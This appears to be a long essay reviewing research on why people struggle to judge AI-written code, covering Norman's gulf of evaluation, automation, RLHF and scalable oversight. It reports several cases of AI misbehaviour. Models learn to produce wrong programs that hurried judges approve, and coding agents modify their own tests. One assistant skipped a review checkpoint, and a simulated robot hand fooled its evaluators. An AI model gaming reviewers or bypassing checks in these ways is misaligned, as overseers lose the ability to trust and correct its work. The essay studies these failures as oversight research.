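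They insist that this differs from the gulf of evaluation, which they attribute to unclear feedback from the interface. That reading of Norman is narrow, because one of the gulf's four segments was comparison with the user's goals. His letter writer, who knew only that the draft didn't look right, had much the same problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), similarly describes the gulf of evaluation as a failure to interpret a system's output, and envisioning as a new challenge.

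Subramonyam and colleagues suggest why people may find delegated work hard to evaluate. If people develop their standards partly by doing the work, delegating it may leave them without standards to apply. Their evidence is indirect. They cite a study of artists drawing still lifes, in which experts gave higher ratings to drawings by those who rearranged and handled the objects. This suggests that exploring a problem helps people make good work, but it doesn't test whether exploration helps them judge someone else's work.

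### The intent gap

A user with vague intentions may still get the right program if the model guesses well, so the quality of the program is a separate question from the user's ability to judge it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the intent gap as the distance between what a user means and what a program does. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the program does and what the user can tell about it.

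Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model writes a one-line Python function that keeps one copy. The function is right only if the user intended that, and the user's ability to tell depends on what they can observe.

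| What the user meant | User runs the function on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | User sees only code they cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | Code is right, and the user can tell | Code is right, but the user cannot tell |
| Remove every repeated number | Code is wrong, and the user can tell | Code is wrong, and the user cannot tell |

The bottom left cell has a wide intent gap and a narrow gulf of evaluation, because the unwanted 2 is easy to see. In the top right cell, the intent gap has closed but the gulf is wide. The user's choice of example also matters, because both readings give the same output on the list [5, 6, 7], so running the function would not show which one the model had chosen.

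A better model could narrow the intent gap even if its work remained just as hard to check. A better display could help people find errors, though it might not prevent any. Lahiri argues that AI amplifies the intent gap because it produces code faster than people can review it and because the code looks right even when it contains subtle errors. Both reasons seem more relevant to the gulf of evaluation, since they concern people's failure to notice mistakes.

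Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, use the term differently, to mean the gap between what a software team intends and what it has written down. Somebody has to write down what is missing to close this gap, whereas a model can close the gap in Lahiri's sense by guessing correctly, even if the request never improves.

### How the reviewer's position differs

Norman assumed that users start with goals and compare the outcome with them. The bather, for example, wants warm water before touching the taps. But a user may never have formulated an implicit requirement, such as the shop owner's wish that customers stay logged in when the server restarts. Norman also noted that evaluating an outcome often leads to new goals. Still, his users usually had some goal to compare the outcome with, whereas someone reviewing generated code may have no goal that covers an important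 requirement.

Developers form some of the missing goals as they write code by hand. A developer writing the line that hashes passwords has to name a method, and may stop to ask whether MD5 is good enough. Someone who asks a model for a login system doesn't write that line, so nothing prompts the question. Writing code by hand doesn't help much with omissions, though. A developer can forget token expiry just as easily as a model can, because it's possible to write the code without making a decision about it.

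The reviewer also relies on a summary that the coding agent writes anew each time, and nobody checks that summary before the reviewer reads it. The agent's developer can influence what its summaries are generally like, partly through training on human approval, which has problems of its own. In Norman's example, a designer wrote the labels in advance, and every owner of the same refrigerator saw the same ones. The labels on Norman's refrigerator were misleading, but the designer could correct them for everyone.

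Fixed software still produces some of what the reviewer sees, including the diff, which therefore doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of its own work. But the diff is much further from the user's goals than a summary in plain English. The reviewer therefore has to choose between a dependable record that is hard to interpret and a readable summary that may be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points to failures in real use that arise from mismatches between what developers intend and what agents interpret, implement or report.

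A model's summary of its code can be true and still mislead the user. Suppose the model has kept one copy of each number and reports that it "removed duplicates from the list". A user who wanted to remove every number that appeared more than once will probably take this as confirmation, because it repeats their own words. Tests written by the same agent may share the misreading. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts coding agents with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Few people read a compiler's output either, but coding agents, unlike compilers, have to infer what an underspecified request meant and may modify their own tests.

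Finally, a person who delegates to an agent didn't perform the steps and has no memory of them to draw on when reviewing the result. Norman's refrigerator owner might forget the old settings after a day, but had at least chosen the new ones. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on building a grading system, calls the shift from autocomplete to agents an "oversight inversion". Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, so every change went through the developer. An agent can make and commit a series of changes before the developer's intended checkpoint. In this project, the finished system required a person to accept or override every AI grade, but the team had made the equivalent check on the coding assistant a preference rather than a requirement, and the assistant proceeded without it.

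In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation of tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edited the files directly, showed each edit as a diff and summarised its work. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

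The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on twelve questions about their own code (a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, p < 0.002). Students had to recognise parts of the code, explain the purpose of a snippet, and predict what would happen if a snippet changed. The agent group did worse on every type of question except prediction. When both groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot, the agent group's initial advantage largely disappeared.

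These students were not reviewing code for unstated requirements. They also answered without their full code in front of them, so the result partly reflects memory, whereas a reviewer can reread a file. But the agent group also did worse at explaining snippets shown on the screen, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The results suggest that diffs and summaries do not fully replace the understanding people gain by writing code. Students who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, but this is a correlation, and those habits may not have been the cause.

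### Automation and feedback

Long before coding agents, Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that when people delegate work to machines, problems come mainly from poor feedback, not from automation as such. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it could no longer keep the plane stable, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

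Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, this too is a kind of automation. But the first officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction, and the crew would have looked for the reason. In another case, a second officer noticed that fuel was falling in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding the engines. He didn't know why, but his comment led the crew to discover a large leak that the autopilot had been quietly compensating for.

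In both cases, the crew could have seen the problem, because the autopilot turned the same control wheel that the pilots used. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, although he had read the accident report. A reviewer may similarly miss a decisive line in a long diff, even though it is visible.

In 1989, Norman thought that nobody knew how to build a machine that would comment on its work as a good colleague does. Simple alarms were a poor substitute because they were unreliable and too numerous. Language models have removed part of this obstacle, since they can describe an anomaly in ordinary words. They don't always do so, as the Django run in Xu and colleagues' study showed. The first officer's remark helps only because the captain knows how a plane should handle. A shop owner without similar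 knowledge of software may get little from a remark that the program keeps sessions in memory.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that better feedback would be enough. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks, with less of the practice that the easy ones used to provide. Bainbridge calls monitoring an impossible task when a computer has been installed because it makes better decisions than people. The operator can't check those decisions by making them again. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do so.

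In software, automated tests and other tools can similarly catch many of the errors that somebody specified in advance, which leaves the reviewer to check requirements that nobody wrote down. But Bainbridge's argument applies best when the machine is better than the person at the judgement the person has to check. A model may be more reliable than a shop owner on password storage but less reliable on how the owner treats returning customers, so the owner's judgement is still worth having on the second question.

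Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator may have to act within minutes or seconds, and concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A pull request can wait longer than that, but large numbers of them may recreate the pressure. Current reviewers may also be relying on skills they acquired by writing code themselves. Bainbridge had the same worry about former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the plant by hand.

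Norman cited Bainbridge's paper in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a later talk on self-driving cars. He said that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because its supervisors learn to expect success. He recommended that people collaborate with automation instead of supervising it, and that they continually make the high-level decisions. For code, this would mean involving users while the model writes the program. Bainbridge suggests that operators may learn little about a process if a good display makes the information so easy to absorb that they never have to think about it. An excellent summary could have the same effect on a code reviewer.

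### Commissioning work from an expert

None of this may seem unique to AI. A shop owner who hires a programmer didn't write the code, can't read it, relies on the programmer's account of it, and may never have thought about sessions. Norman's thought experiment treats the first officer as a kind of automation, and one of his cases involved no automation. In 1979, a first officer warned his captain that their approach to an airport on Cape Cod was too low. The captain rarely answered such calls, so when he didn't answer this one, the first officer failed to realise that the captain was incapacitated, and the plane crashed.

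The gulf of evaluation existed before language models. Human experts also miss unstated requirements, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected some human-written code too. But this offers limited reassurance, because clients seldom cross the gulf by inspecting an expert's work. They rely on arrangements that make inspection less necessary.

As Tacheny and colleagues describe it, a developer given a thin task description could fill the gaps by drawing on knowledge of the system, remembering earlier discussions and asking colleagues. An agent can ask questions too, but the person instructing it may not know the answers, and the agent may guess and return something that looks complete. This account is plausible, but it comes from a proposal for organising software teams that about ten employees of one company have used, and the controlled comparison has not yet been done.

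A hired developer also has a reputation to protect, and so has some reason to mention a shortcut that will cause trouble later. A client who is unsure can ask another developer, whose habits will probably differ. Haing and colleagues' results suggest that another attempt by the same model is a weaker second opinion.

In other respects, a client may be better off with an agent than with a human developer. The software around an agent can keep a complete record of its work, which no human developer could recall, and the client can easily request another test or a simpler explanation. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent as the primary developer of a healthcare platform she could not have built alone. She could not realistically review all of the source code, so she had to control the work in other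 ways. The record and the extra tests are useful to someone in her position only if she can work out what to look for.

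## Scalable oversight and the limits of the reviewer's knowledge

AI developers train their models partly on people's judgements of the models' output, but those people, like a client who cannot inspect an expert's work, may not be able to tell good output from bad. This is the problem of scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor may therefore lack time, ability or both. Researchers also use the term for methods meant to solve the problem, such as training one model to find errors in another's work.

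People who judge a model's output during training have much the same difficulty as a code reviewer who faces Norman's gulf of evaluation, but their mistakes have further consequences because the model learns from them. An owner who misreads the controls of Norman's refrigerator ends up with warm milk, but the refrigerator itself doesn't change.

### Judging and producing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

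The method relies on the premise that judging an output is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not write a sorting program can still check that a list is in alphabetical order. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that judging is typically easier.

The sorting example works because the request contains the standard. When a requirement is implicit, the judge has to supply the standard as well as apply it. In a short program, checking whether login tokens expire takes a few seconds. But to think of checking, the judge has to know that a thief can use a stolen token until it expires, and the program's author needed the same knowledge to write the code properly. Judging this part of the task is therefore hardly easier than producing it. Judging is somewhat easier when the choice is visible in the code, because a line that names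 MD5 may remind a knowledgeable reader that better methods exist, whereas there is no line to remind the reader of a missing expiry.

Researchers usually worry that people will lose the ability to judge models' output as the models improve. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess it reliably. But when requirements are unstated, a reviewer can fail to judge even a tiny program written by a weak model. A security engineer could judge the dozen-line login program in a minute or two, while a shop owner could study it all day and miss the same problems. Whether the review succeeds depends on what the reviewer knows and depends little on the model's ability.

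Training can teach a model to leave out features that its judges don't know to look for. Suppose two login programs, A and B, are identical except that A's tokens expire and B's do not. Let r be the score the reward model learns to give. If the judges never think about expiry, they will rate the programs equally, so r(A) = r(B), and training does not push the model to include expiry. In practice, the judges may notice that A is longer, or that it logs them out while they are trying it. If this lowers A's score by some amount c, then r(B) − r(A) = c > 0, and training favours the program without expiry, even though the judges don't know that anything is missing from it.

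This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective that the proxy represents. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer with invented references, which looks well sourced until somebody checks them. Collecting people's preferences usually doesn't include that time-consuming step. An unstated requirement can be harder to deal with, because a judge checking a login program has to know what to look for, while anyone checking a citation already knows that the source has to exist.

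### What reviewers approved after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether RLHF makes a model's work better or only more likely to win approval. They distinguish three rewards. R* is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. R^human is the approval of an individual judge with limited time, and R^train is an automatic stand-in for that approval, which the training maximises. The concern is that training will raise R^train and R^human but not R*.

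In the programming experiment, ten students with experience in Python judged programs that a small model had written to solve algorithmic problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own test cases and run the code, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate human judgement. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They counted a program as truly correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

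After the model's training, the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate of false approvals rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard.

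Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the full set of tests. Its programs became more correct, and false approvals increased much less than with the two-test reward. This supports the idea that the problem came from rewarding what a hurried judge would check. The effect can occur without any intent to mislead.

Later work has weakened the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found serious flaws, especially in a second experiment where the model answered questions about stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward plausible arguments but could not identify true ones.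 When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The programming experiment had milder flaws. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programming. Wen and colleagues reply there that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story was meant to simulate judges without time to read it.

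Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of either experiment, and they accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The programming result is therefore reasonable evidence that the effect can occur, but poor evidence of its size in current models. Review may also be harder than this result suggests when requirements are implicit. The students had a description of each problem, which gave them most of the standard for judging the programs, and they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong ones.

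### CriticGPT

Another model may be able to point out errors that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to critique code written by ChatGPT. They needed code with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as though they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least some of the time, then rated several critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

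For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, the preference was smaller, at 63%.

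McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they lacked knowledge about matters such as particular Python libraries, and some bugs were difficult. An extra half hour would presumably have helped them make more comments more than it would have filled gaps in their knowledge.

CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, including trivial complaints and bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this to some extent. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

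r + λn

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a weight they could set. Raising λ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and report more imaginary ones. They did not know which setting would help human judges most.

The CriticGPT study also tested teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The teams also raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. Since they helped mainly by removing comments, there is little reason to expect that they would have supplied a requirement the critic had missed.

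A single reviewer can also miss serious problems. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the example again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" examples without a critique, the rating dropped substantially only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% comes from examples that the critic had picked out. Still, ChatGPT's developers were rewarding some clearly flawed answers as perfect.

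The design has an important limit for unstated requirements, because contractors comparing critiques could see a description of the known bug. That description gave them a standard to judge against, and they agreed with each other more when they had it. A reviewer reading a critique of a new login program has no such description, and so no easy way to notice what the critique leaves out. The code samples were also short, unlike the work of a coding agent that edits many files.

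### AI reviewers in 2026

Some projects now routinely use AI to review AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents and found that 248,641 of them (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Haing and colleagues' results suggest that this may be a weak check, although one product can run on several models, so the writer and reviewer may have been different models.

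*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides a measure of how good current AI reviewers are. In the study, three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. Agents had written the patches to resolve Django issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and every patch passed the benchmark's own tests. Under stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The reviewers could read the project, run code and write tests, but could not see the stricter tests or the official fix.

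| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

More effort generally helped, but every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. In most settings, the reviewers raised few false alarms. Shen and colleagues estimate that if one in six submitted patches is wrong, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% among those submitted to 91.2% among those accepted. That is a useful improvement at about 12 cents a review, but a project that relied on it alone would still merge many errors.

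The models often accepted a wrong patch after finding the defect. Across all settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch. Of these, 111 described the defect that made the patch wrong, and another 64 described it in part. Only 106 raised no concern. In the 111 reviews that described the defect, the models went wrong in judging whether it mattered.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the reviewer may have thought the issue did not require the behaviour in question. They did not test this explanation, but it has some support. The stricter tests were derived from Django's official fix, so they could check for behaviour that was not in the issue. In a separate exercise, Opus judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Most of the rest were unclear. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the 6 patches and 17 of the 32. Without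 those 32 patches, the study no longer shows that any of the models catches more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort.

The instructions may also have contributed. The reviewer was to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to treat remarks about style, security and performance as feedback. A reviewer following these instructions could point out that a login program hashes passwords with MD5 and still pass the code, so a person who saw only the verdict would not learn about the MD5 hashing.

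In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer had found a real defect that the official fix shares. These counted as false alarms because Django's developers had accepted the same behaviour, not because the reviewer had misread the code.

Knowing the official fix did not seem to help either. Opus could reproduce much of the fix from memory for many issues. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, and 31% where it recalled only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept one that looks similar. But issues with well-remembered fixes may also be harder to review.

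The study covers a single project and one family of models, and two of the models tested, Opus and Sonnet, also classified the reviews' findings. Shen and Zhang belong to a project that uses AI review to decide whether to accept code, although their results are not favorable to the approach. The rates may not carry over to other code, but the 111 reviews show that a reviewer can find a defect without knowing whether it violates a requirement.

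### Two readers of the same list

Suppose a shop owner and a security engineer each receive the same accurate, complete, plain-language list of the choices in the login program. Both have as much time as they want and read every line, including one about how the program scrambles each password with a method called MD5 before storing it.

Both readers now know what the program does with passwords. The engineer objects because computers can calculate MD5 so quickly that a thief with a copy of the database could test huge numbers of guessed passwords. The owner does not know this, so sees no reason to object and goes on to the next entry. Nothing is hidden from the owner, and a clearer description of what the program does would not help.

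In Norman's terms, the display is good and the owner has perceived it correctly. But like the owner of Norman's refrigerator, this owner lacks a conceptual model, in this case one that connects the choice to its consequences.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw a related distinction between problems of human oversight. One problem is that people may not see everything they need to. In an experiment they describe, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as grasping it. A second camera angle would presumably have exposed this. Casper and colleagues call the problem tractable, meaning better methods could address it within RLHF.

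"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls it a fundamental limitation of RLHF that people can judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. In one study it cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The shop owner has the same problem, but the case is less hopeless than the word "fundamental" suggests, because the engineer already has the missing knowledge and the owner could ask. The owner would have nobody to ask if a system's work were beyond every available expert.

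The list could include a warning that MD5 is unsafe, which would help the owner. But the warning would add an expert's assessment to the description of the code, and the owner would have to take that assessment on trust. Writing it would also require knowing that MD5 is unsafe, so the model that chose MD5 may be unable to supply the warning.

A better entry might read, "Anyone who copied the database could probably recover many customers' passwords." This shortens what Hutchins and colleagues called semantic distance, because it describes the choice in terms of something the owner cares about. The owner can now supply the standard for judging it, since no shop owner wants customers' passwords stolen. Writing the entry still took security knowledge, so the improved display delivers knowledge from elsewhere.

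The engineer's knowledge has limits too. Suppose the engineer recommends that tokens expire after fifteen minutes, which would be sensible for a bank. The shop's main customers are cafés that spend an hour putting together a weekly order, and they would lose their work. Only the owner knows how these customers order, and that information isn't in the code, the list or any security textbook. Judging the program well takes the engineer's knowledge of a choice's consequences and the owner's knowledge of whether they are acceptable.

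Better display can therefore be enough when the reviewer would recognise a problem on seeing it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents choose what to show according to the task and the user. For a web page, the agent would show the page itself, so the user can judge the design at a glance. This should work well, because people have opinions about how their own website looks. For a program that processes data, the agent might provide a summary that includes how the program handled missing values. This would help a user who knows how missing values ought to be handled, but other users would be no more able to judge the summary than the shop owner was to judge MD5.

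Professionals also seem to feel that they lack standards for review. In a survey reported in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), 23 of 50 respondents wanted support with review standards for AI-generated code, while 15 wanted tools for monitoring and tracing it. The survey was small, and wanting support with standards could mean several things, but the results suggest that more visibility would not satisfy everyone.

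One response is to have people check the standards instead of the code. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that even when a system is more capable than its supervisor, people can still judge the decisions that each change is checked against, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. One such decision might be that login tokens must expire. This could greatly reduce how much people have to read, but somebody has to think of each rule first, so the approach helps less with requirements that nobody has written down.

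### What an AI critic adds

An AI critic might take the engineer's place. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that this was insecure, partly because other directories could have similar names. A file in "/safedir_old", for instance, would pass the check. The critic supplied knowledge that many users would have lacked.

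But the user also has to judge the critic's comment. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a user who could not find the real bug may not recognise an imaginary one either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about other methods of scalable oversight, which move the burden of judging elsewhere. In debate, for example, two models argue for and against a claim, and a person judges their arguments instead of the task itself. One model might tell the shop owner that MD5 is unsafe, and the other that it is good enough for a small shop. The owner would then have to decide between two arguments about cryptography.

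McAleese and colleagues note that much of the early evidence for debate came from questions about short stories the judges had not read. A debater can quote the decisive passage from a story, and the judge already knows how to read one. The experiments are thus closer to the display problem than to the shop owner's problem, and they provide little evidence about whether a judge can use an argument that depends on unfamiliar expertise.

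A criticism is easier to check when the critic can demonstrate the problem. The user of the file function doesn't need to trust CriticGPT, because they can put a file in "/safedir_old" and see whether the function opens it. Current reviewers often provide this kind of evidence. In Shen and colleagues' study, 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included a specific input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run and its output. Checking such evidence can require much less knowledge than finding the defect.

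A demonstration can also mislead. A critic could show the shop owner a password it had recovered from a copy of the database, and the owner could be alarmed without understanding hashing. But if the password was "123456", the critic could have recovered it just as well from a database that used bcrypt, so the owner still depends on the critic to choose a fair test.

A critic also cannot show that it has thought of everything. If it reports no problems with the login program, the owner cannot independently tell whether there are none or the critic missed them. If the critic has far more security expertise than the owner and is usually right, trusting it is sensible, as it would be with a good engineer. But the owner has to base that trust on the critic's record on similar work, not on the review itself. Somebody would still have to tell even a critic with an excellent security record that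 the cafés need an hour to place their orders.

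## When a reviewer can check an unstated requirement

A shop owner with no engineer to ask and no AI critic to consult has to judge the login program alone. Norman's theory suggests when this can work. Each of the four segments of his gulf of evaluation gives a condition for checking a requirement that nobody wrote down:

- Display: the code or its behaviour shows the relevant fact.
- Perception: the reviewer notices that fact.
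- Interpretation: the reviewer understands it.
- Comparison: the reviewer holds the requirement, and so has something to compare the fact with.

These conditions extend Norman's analysis and are not an established result. They apply to an unaided reviewer, who can run the program and perhaps read it, but has no list of assumptions, no critic and nobody to ask.

A reviewer has to meet all four conditions to catch a violation. If a reviewer meets each condition nine times out of ten when the earlier ones hold, they will catch 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of violations. If they almost never meet one of the conditions, improving the other three will barely increase the share they catch.

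Comparing what a program does with what it should do is the last stage of evaluation, but the requirement often matters much earlier. A program behaves differently in different situations, and a reviewer sees only the ones they try. A reviewer who already thinks that customers should stay logged in may restart the server to check whether they do, but without that requirement in mind, they have little reason to try a restart.

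### The login program's five choices

The table applies the conditions to two reviewers. One is the shop's owner, who cannot program and tries the login page in a browser. The other is an experienced developer who reads all of the code but knows little about the shop. The entries are judgements about what is likely, not measurements.

| Choice | Reviewer | Display | Perception | Interpretation | Comparison |
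|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 hashing | Owner | Nothing in normal use | No | No | Only that passwords should be safe |
| | Developer | One line | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens without expiry | Owner | Only on returning much later | Unlikely | No | No |
| | Developer | No line shows it | Only if looking for it | Yes, once noticed | Usually |
| Bare exception | Owner | After three wrong passwords | Yes, if they try it | The message, not its effect on other software | For customers only |
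| | Developer | One line | Likely | Yes | Only with the project's conventions |
| Sessions in memory | Owner | Only after a restart | Yes, by then | The effect, not the cause | Yes |
| | Developer | One line | Likely | Yes | Only with knowledge of how the shop runs |
| Linear search | Owner | Only with many accounts or under load | Yes, by then | The effect, not the cause | Yes |
| | Developer | A short loop | Likely | Yes | Only with the number of accounts |

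Of these choices, a short trial is likely to reveal only the bare exception, and only if the owner enters a wrong password three times. The owner can tell that the resulting message would confuse a customer. But Wu also points out that the exception has no HTTP status code, the number a web server sends to other software to indicate what went wrong. Looking at the login page won't reveal this omission.

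The owner can judge the sessions and the linear search without knowing how to program, because customers will complain when they have to log in again or wait too long. By then, the shop will already be using the program. The owner may also not connect the complaints with the restart, much as Norman's refrigerator owner could not explain the warm milk. The owner can still tell that something is wrong, but not knowing the cause makes it harder to fix.

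MD5 hashing never shows in normal use, but the developer can find it by reading one line of code. The developer can see the session storage and the linear search just as easily, but cannot judge them without facts about the shop. For example, keeping sessions in a dictionary in memory may be adequate if the server restarts only once a year, at night. So the developer mostly has trouble comparing the code with the shop's needs, while the owner mostly has trouble because the program doesn't display these problems.

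Token expiry is hard for both the developer and the owner to check. A program that expired its tokens would typically store a time with each one and compare it with the clock on later visits. The login program does neither, and nothing in the code marks the omission. The line that creates a token could look the same in a program that handled expiry elsewhere. A developer who knows that tokens should expire may therefore not think to check. Trying the program doesn't help much either, because an owner who comes back the next day and is still logged in will probably find this convenient and not recognize it as a fault.

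Looking for omissions also produces false alarms. Wu's description mentions that the tokens have no signature, a code that lets a server detect forgeries. A signature would add little if the program looks up each random token in its own records, as this one seems to. So the developer has to think of a missing feature and then decide whether the program needs it.

### Understanding code and noticing its faults

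People who have learned some programming can misunderstand even a short function that they can see in full. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 students at the level of a first programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function, predicted its output for three inputs, then read a function that a model had written for the same problem and predicted what it would actually return. They succeeded on only 32.5% of the 160 attempts.

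In one problem, the function had to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty version did both but then reversed every word again. The students could see the description, a worked example and the whole function, so their main difficulty was presumably interpreting what they saw. Zi and colleagues attribute the errors partly to unfamiliar Python syntax and to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it enough. Predicting exact outputs is a stricter test than sensing that something is wrong, but a shop owner who has never studied programming would presumably do worse than these students.

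Perception is harder to measure, because a reviewer can look at a line without noticing what is wrong with it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as AI-generated. Some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw the same segment without it, so the quality of the code could not explain a difference in how they read it.

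The label made participants look at the code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line segment. But it did not change the length of their eye movements. Khojah and colleagues use this length to measure thoroughness, because short movements suggest close reading and long ones suggest scanning. Many participants still said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers had inserted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

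The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants treated the prompt at least partly as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. This is a sensible way to check explicit requirements, but it does little to reveal a missing implicit one when the code matches its prompt very well, as the login program does.

### How much review happens

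*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, when most AI tools for programmers still suggested code as people typed. Quicker methods of checking generated code tended to be more common. Of those who answered the question about checking, 74% said they often inspected the code quickly by eye, 71% often used tools such as syntax checkers, 69% often ran it, and 64% often examined its logic in detail. Only 38% often consulted documentation.

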